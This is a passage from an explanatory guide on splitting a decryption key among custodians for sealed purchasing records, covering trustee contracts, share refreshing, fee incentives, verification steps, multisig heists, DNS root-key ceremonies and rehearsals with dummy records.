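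Sui gives two of three and three of five as example thresholds, and says the choice should reflect how sensitive the data is and how long people will need it. If too many servers shut down, nobody can recover the data. Three of five is safer than two of three by the estimates made for the IACR's election.

The advice about contracts also suits the law firm in B that serves as the trustee. Its terms might be:

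| Subject | What the trustee agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Conflicts | Disclose all work for the two companies, their owners and their competitors, and report changes within five working days |
| Requests | Acknowledge within two working days; send a signed approval or a reasoned refusal within 14 days |
| Legal demands | Tell both companies before complying, unless the law forbids it |
| Storage | Keep the share in dedicated hardware on its own premises, with a backup at a second site |
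| Liability | Pay a fixed sum for skipping a check, staying silent or joining an improper opening |
| Term | Serve until the last record expires, or give six months' notice |
| Successor | Name another firm in B that has no conflicts |

Several of these terms have precedents in the rules for the volunteers who help guard the DNS root key. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the key ceremonies, sets out those rules in *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Volunteers who hold a share of the backup key must prove every year that they still have it and bring it in every five years for a test or an update. Volunteers who attend the regular ceremonies must immediately report anything that may have compromised their access. All of them undergo background checks every five years and should be able to reach an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after IANA announces it. When they retire, they hand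 over to a successor at a final ceremony, and IANA keeps a pool of vetted candidates.

A steel dispute can wait longer than 72 hours, so the trustee's terms allow 14 days for an answer.

If police in B demand the share, the law may forbid the trustee to warn anyone. The contract can require the trustee to state each quarter that no demand has arrived, so that a missing statement signals a possible demand. However, a court might treat the omission as a breach of secrecy. If the trustee can give notice, the other custodians can replace their own shares, which makes the trustee's share useless.

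The custodians do this by refreshing their shares. In the small example with the modulus 13, the key is 7 and the shares 11, 2 and 6 lie on the line 7 + 4x. The custodians jointly choose a random line through zero, say 3x, and each adds the line's value at its own position to its share. The new shares are 1, 8 and 2, which lie on the line 7 + 7x. The key is still 7, so it still opens the old records, but a mix of old and new shares doesn't recover it. For example, combining custodian 1's old share with custodian 3's new one gives 9 instead of 7.

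Refreshing is also the right way to replace a trustee. If the outgoing firm passed its share to its successor, both firms would know it. After a refresh, the outgoing firm's share works only with other old shares, which the remaining custodians should have destroyed.

Sui suggests another way to change key servers, in which developers encrypt the data under an ordinary key and use Seal to protect only that key. They can later move the key to new servers without moving the data. For the purchasing records, this would require someone to keep or recover thousands of ordinary keys. The former custodians could also open any record whose old encrypted key someone had copied. Refreshing avoids the first problem, and it avoids the second if the custodians destroy their old shares.

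Liability can bias the trustee's decisions. Suppose the trustee owes 500,000 euros whenever it approves an improper request and 50,000 whenever it refuses a proper one. It minimizes its expected liability by refusing any request that has more than a 9 percent chance of being improper (50,000 ÷ 550,000), so it would probably refuse many that a judge would uphold. A better rule ties liability to the trustee's conduct. A trustee that made every check on an agreed list and gave its reasons in writing should owe nothing, even if its answer later proves wrong.

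### Retainer or fee per opening

Suppose the trustee needs ten hours to check a request and could otherwise sell those hours for 3,000 euros. If it receives only a flat retainer, each request it checks costs it 3,000 euros in lost income, so it has a reason to delay or to refuse after a quick look.

A fee per opening has the opposite effect. With 5,000 euros for each partial decryption, the trustee profits from approving a request and loses money if it finds a reason to refuse. A fixed fee for each reasoned answer, say 4,000 euros, removes this difference:

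| What the trustee does | Retainer only | 5,000 euros per partial decryption | 4,000 euros per reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and approves | −3,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 |
| Checks and refuses | −3,000 | −3,000 | +1,000 |
| Approves without checking | 0 | +5,000 | +4,000 |
| Ignores the request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The amounts leave out the retainer, which the trustee receives either way. A small retainer plus a fee per answer looks like the best combination, because the retainer covers storage and rehearsals. But the trustee could still save 3,000 euros by skipping the check and inventing its reasons. A penalty of 50,000 euros would deter this only if the trustee expected at least a 6 percent chance of getting caught, which rehearsals with forged requests could provide.

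The trustee's fee should come from an account that both companies fund equally. If the company making the request paid the trustee directly, the trustee would have a reason to please whichever company asked more often. The arbitration panel can make the losing company repay the other's half afterwards.

### What to check before releasing a partial decryption

For each request, a custodian should go through four steps:

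1. Confirm the request with the company that made it, using contact details from the original agreement and not from the request. Check that it concerns a real dispute between the two companies and asks for no more than the dispute requires.
2. Obtain the decision that authorises the opening directly from the court or arbitration panel. Check its signature, its date, and whether an objection is still pending.
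3. Find the record in the custodian's own index, compute the fingerprint of the encrypted file, and compare it with the fingerprint in the decision.
4. Encrypt the partial decryption so that only the agreed combiner can read it.

The arbitration panel shouldn't belong to the institute in C that holds a share. Otherwise, an intruder at the institute could forge the panel's decision and also supply one of the four partial decryptions.

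Checking the exact record is important because a custodian's hardware will apply its share to any number it receives. Someone with permission to open the log of a March order could submit the number C from a June order instead. A list of forbidden records wouldn't prevent this. In simple schemes, the requester can multiply C by a random factor, get the custodians to decrypt the product, and then use the public key to remove the factor's effect. The disguised number matches nothing on the list. Custodians should therefore decrypt only numbers that they find in the index under the identifier in the decision. (More careful schemes tie each ciphertext to its identifier, so that the hardware can reject an altered one.)

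At 1,000 records a day and 100 bytes per entry, an index of six years of purchases takes up only about 220 megabytes. The manufacturer's logging software can send the new entries to all six custodians every day.

Seal shows why each record needs its own identifier. Its servers derive one fixed key for each identifier, and that key decrypts everything encrypted under that identifier, past or future. Sui warns that revoking a user's access stops new key requests but can't take back a key the user already has.

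### Honest signers who see a false screen

Custodians can follow the rules and still approve the wrong thing together. On 16 October 2024, an attacker stole about 50 million dollars from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform. Important transactions there needed three of 11 signatures, according to Halborn's *Explained* and QuillAudits' *Yet Again?* (2025). According to The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen*, the three signers were trusted, long-standing developers who worked in different places and used hardware wallets, devices that keep a signing key off the computer.

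The attack had begun a month earlier with a message that seemed to come from a former contractor. It asked a developer for comments on a document, and the developer shared the document with colleagues, which infected several computers. During a routine change, the developers' screens then showed the transaction they expected while their wallets signed a different one. According to SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers*, Radiant said its usual checks and simulations had revealed no obvious discrepancy. Radiant has an interest in making the attack sound undetectable, but its account suggests that checks help little if signers read the results on the same infected computer. Radiant announced in June 2026 that it was shutting down, according to The Daily Hodl's *DeFi Platform Radiant Capital Shutting Down Following $50,000,000 Hack* (2026).

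Four months after the Radiant theft, on 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. Its wallet required at least three signatures, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose web interface Bybit used, and altered the interface so that it misbehaved only for Bybit. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but they handed control of the wallet to the attackers. Their signing devices may have shown part of the real transaction, but in a form that is hard to read, and the signers didn't check it carefully. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a separate internal service that checked each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft.

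More signers would not have helped if they had all trusted the same interface, and at Radiant, having more of them may have made things worse. If each signer has a 10 percent chance of falling for a malicious document, the attacker fools at least three signers 9 percent of the time when there are 11, but only 0.9 percent of the time when there are five.

The custodians of the purchasing records would be in the same position if they all read requests on one shared portal and an intruder took it over. Suppose some of them also verify each request independently, and each of these has an 80 percent chance of spotting a forgery. The rest approve whatever the portal shows. With a threshold of four of six, the chance that a forged request succeeds is:

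| Custodians who verify independently | Chance that the forgery succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 1.7% |

If nobody verifies independently, the forgery also succeeds with 12 custodians and a threshold of eight. If the supplier is one of six custodians and forges the request, it can add its own share, so the forgery has at least a 5.8 percent chance of success even when the other five all verify. These figures assume that the custodians' checks fail independently, so the custodians shouldn't share a verification tool or a portal. Each should use a separate device that never opens attachments from a request.

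Custodians can also be tricked into giving approvals that an attacker uses later. On 1 April 2026, an attacker took about 280 million dollars from Drift, a trading platform. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports that the attacker had tricked the platform's security council into approving transactions weeks before they took place. According to BlockSec (2026), two of the council's five members signed, and their approvals never expired.

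Partial decryptions never expire. If three custodians send theirs for a request that the panel then withdraws, anyone who kept them needs only one more to open the record. Custodians should therefore exchange signed approvals, and send partial decryptions only after at least four have approved.

### How volunteers guard the internet's root key

The DNS root key is probably the best-documented key that depends on several people. Tamper-resistant hardware holds it at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven volunteer cryptographic officers, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says a ceremony needs smart cards from three of them. IANA tries to have at least four officers attend. If each had a 10 percent chance of dropping out, inviting four instead of three would cut the chance of having too few from 27 percent to 5 percent.

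Seven other volunteers hold cards that can unlock a backup of the key after a disaster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the threshold for this at five of seven.

IANA chooses volunteers from applicants and looks for variety in geography, culture, skills and experience across the group, according to its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. It excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. The late-2026 list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows 21 active volunteers across 17 countries, plus 12 backups. No country appears twice among the seven officers at either site.

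The countries listed for volunteers can understate how many of them one government can reach. In April 2020, ICANN counted three US-based volunteers for the Culpeper site, enough to meet the threshold, although IANA's list puts only two of that year's seven under the United States. The purchasing companies' register of controllers should record where the people who handle a share actually live. Both root-key sites are also in the United States, so US courts can reach the hardware wherever the volunteers live.

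At a ceremony, an administrator follows a detailed script while a witness records every deviation. An outside auditor attends, and the public can watch a live stream. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the annotated script, the computer logs and the footage from three audit cameras for the ceremony of 12 November 2026. IANA kept the following day free in case of problems.

The custodians of the purchasing records can't stream an opening, but they can give both companies a script and a signed log that reveal nothing about the record's contents. These measures protect the records' secrecy less than they protect the root key. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, explained in a 2020 presentation that the root key ceremonies guard mainly against undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key it knows is compromised. But if the supplier reads a price ceiling, detecting the access doesn't undo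 the harm.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) also describes two failures that tested the root-key arrangements within ten weeks. It reports that in ten years of ceremonies, staff had resolved every problem on the same day. Then, on 11 February 2020, a safe in El Segundo failed to open during maintenance. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off some of the safe's defences. Staff worried that the volunteers would have to fly home before he finished. The ceremony took place four days late.

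By the time of the next ceremony, in April, the pandemic had stopped most travel. If ICANN had held no ceremony at all, checks on DNS data would have started to fail in July. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) list four options, from best to worst:

- Hold the ceremony as planned.
- Use only US-based volunteers, with none to spare.
- Use only staff in Los Angeles.
- Stop signing the root zone.

ICANN chose the third option. Four volunteers sent their credentials to four different ICANN employees, and seven people carried out the ceremony in El Segundo while the volunteers took part remotely. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so the next one could wait until 2021.

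When IANA proposed using the volunteers' credentials without the volunteers present, Sergey Myasoedov replied on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. He had reason for concern, because ICANN employees now held four sets of credentials and activating the key took only three. ICANN relied on the auditor, the live stream and the remote volunteers' right to interrupt to deter misuse. This was reasonable because a failure in July would have caused widespread outages, but it temporarily removed the protection the volunteers had provided.

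Davies said that spreading people around the world to prevent collusion becomes "your worst enemy" in such an emergency. The rules had allowed for a ceremony without enough volunteers, but nobody had clearly defined when to hold one.

The purchasing companies have more time than ICANN did, so they don't need such a drastic fallback. Their contract should forbid custodians from lending their shares to one another or to either company. If a custodian can't act for 30 days, its named successor should take over after the others refresh their shares. Refreshing requires at least four working shares, so the custodians must start before three of them are unavailable.

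### Rehearsing with a dummy record

The quarterly ceremonies show IANA regularly that its volunteers and hardware work. The custodians of the purchasing records might go six years without a real request, so they need rehearsals. A rehearsal could work as follows:

1. The arbitration panel writes a fictitious purchase log, and the manufacturer's software seals it under the real public key and adds it to the index.
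2. The panel issues a decision to open it through the usual channels.
3. Each custodian makes its checks and responds.
4. The registry tests each partial decryption separately, combines four of them, and compares the result with the panel's original.

Testing each custodian's contribution separately matters because four working shares could open the dummy record even if two others no longer worked. Opening it reveals no secrets. Custodians shouldn't be able to tell it from a real record, or the test will show only how they behave when they know they are being tested.

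Some of the rehearsal requests should contain an error, such as an expired decision, a changed reply address, or the fingerprint of a different dummy record, so that the right response is to refuse. A custodian that would approve half of all forged requests has only a 6 percent chance of passing four such tests, while one that would approve 5 percent has an 81 percent chance. Rehearsals are therefore good at exposing careless custodians but can't prove that the others are reliable.

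A guide that Michael Lewellen co-wrote for the security firm OpenZeppelin recommends both scheduled drills and surprise tests for blockchain security councils. It also describes software at Optimism that lets the council remove inactive members and keeps the threshold at 75 percent of those who remain. A split key's threshold stays fixed, so if four of six shares are required and one custodian loses its share, four of the remaining five are still required.

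The companies should agree in advance which results require action:

| Result | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| A custodian answers late | Repeat the test within a month; replace the custodian after a second late answer in a year |
| A custodian has lost its share | Refresh all shares within 30 days, and replace the custodian if it was careless |
| One custodian approves a forged request | Find the cause and test it again; replace it if it fails again |
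| Several custodians approve the same forged request | Look for a shared tool or adviser, and repeat the test for common control |
| The neutral custodians miss more than a fifth of proper requests | Recalculate the threshold, after replacing the slowest |

Lost shares need urgent attention. If the manufacturer refuses to open the disputed steel record and the trustee has lost its share, the supplier needs all three other neutral custodians to act. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing to act, the opening fails 27 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent if the trustee's share works. If the trustee still has its share but all four neutral custodians each have a 20 percent chance of failing to act, the opening fails 18 percent of the time.

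If a custodian answers slowly or wrongly approves requests, it is usually better to replace that custodian before changing the threshold. Slow answers are a reason to lower the threshold and wrong approvals are a reason to raise it, but either change also affects the protection against everyone else.

### The trustee's first three years

Suppose that in the first rehearsal, the trustee firm takes 19 days to answer because the only partner who can use the hardware is on holiday. The firm loses its fee for a reasoned answer, and the companies schedule another test. The firm then splits its access among three partners, any two of whom can activate the share, much as Lewellen's guide suggests for organisations that sit on a council. It answers the next request in four days. It also refuses a forged request because the fingerprint in the decision belongs to another record.

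In year three, the firm agrees to merge with one that advises the manufacturer, and reports this within five working days. The companies then recount how many custodians each controller can reach. The manufacturer's count already included itself and perhaps the supplier, so the merger could raise it to three, enough to block any opening.

The firm's named successor, a notary in B, confirms that it has no conflicts. The notary and the five remaining custodians create new shares, and the five destroy their old ones. They open two dummy records, one from before the handover and one from after it, to confirm that the new shares work for both. The departing firm signs a statement that it has destroyed its share and the backup. Nobody can verify this, but even if the firm kept a copy, it would need three other old shares to open anything.
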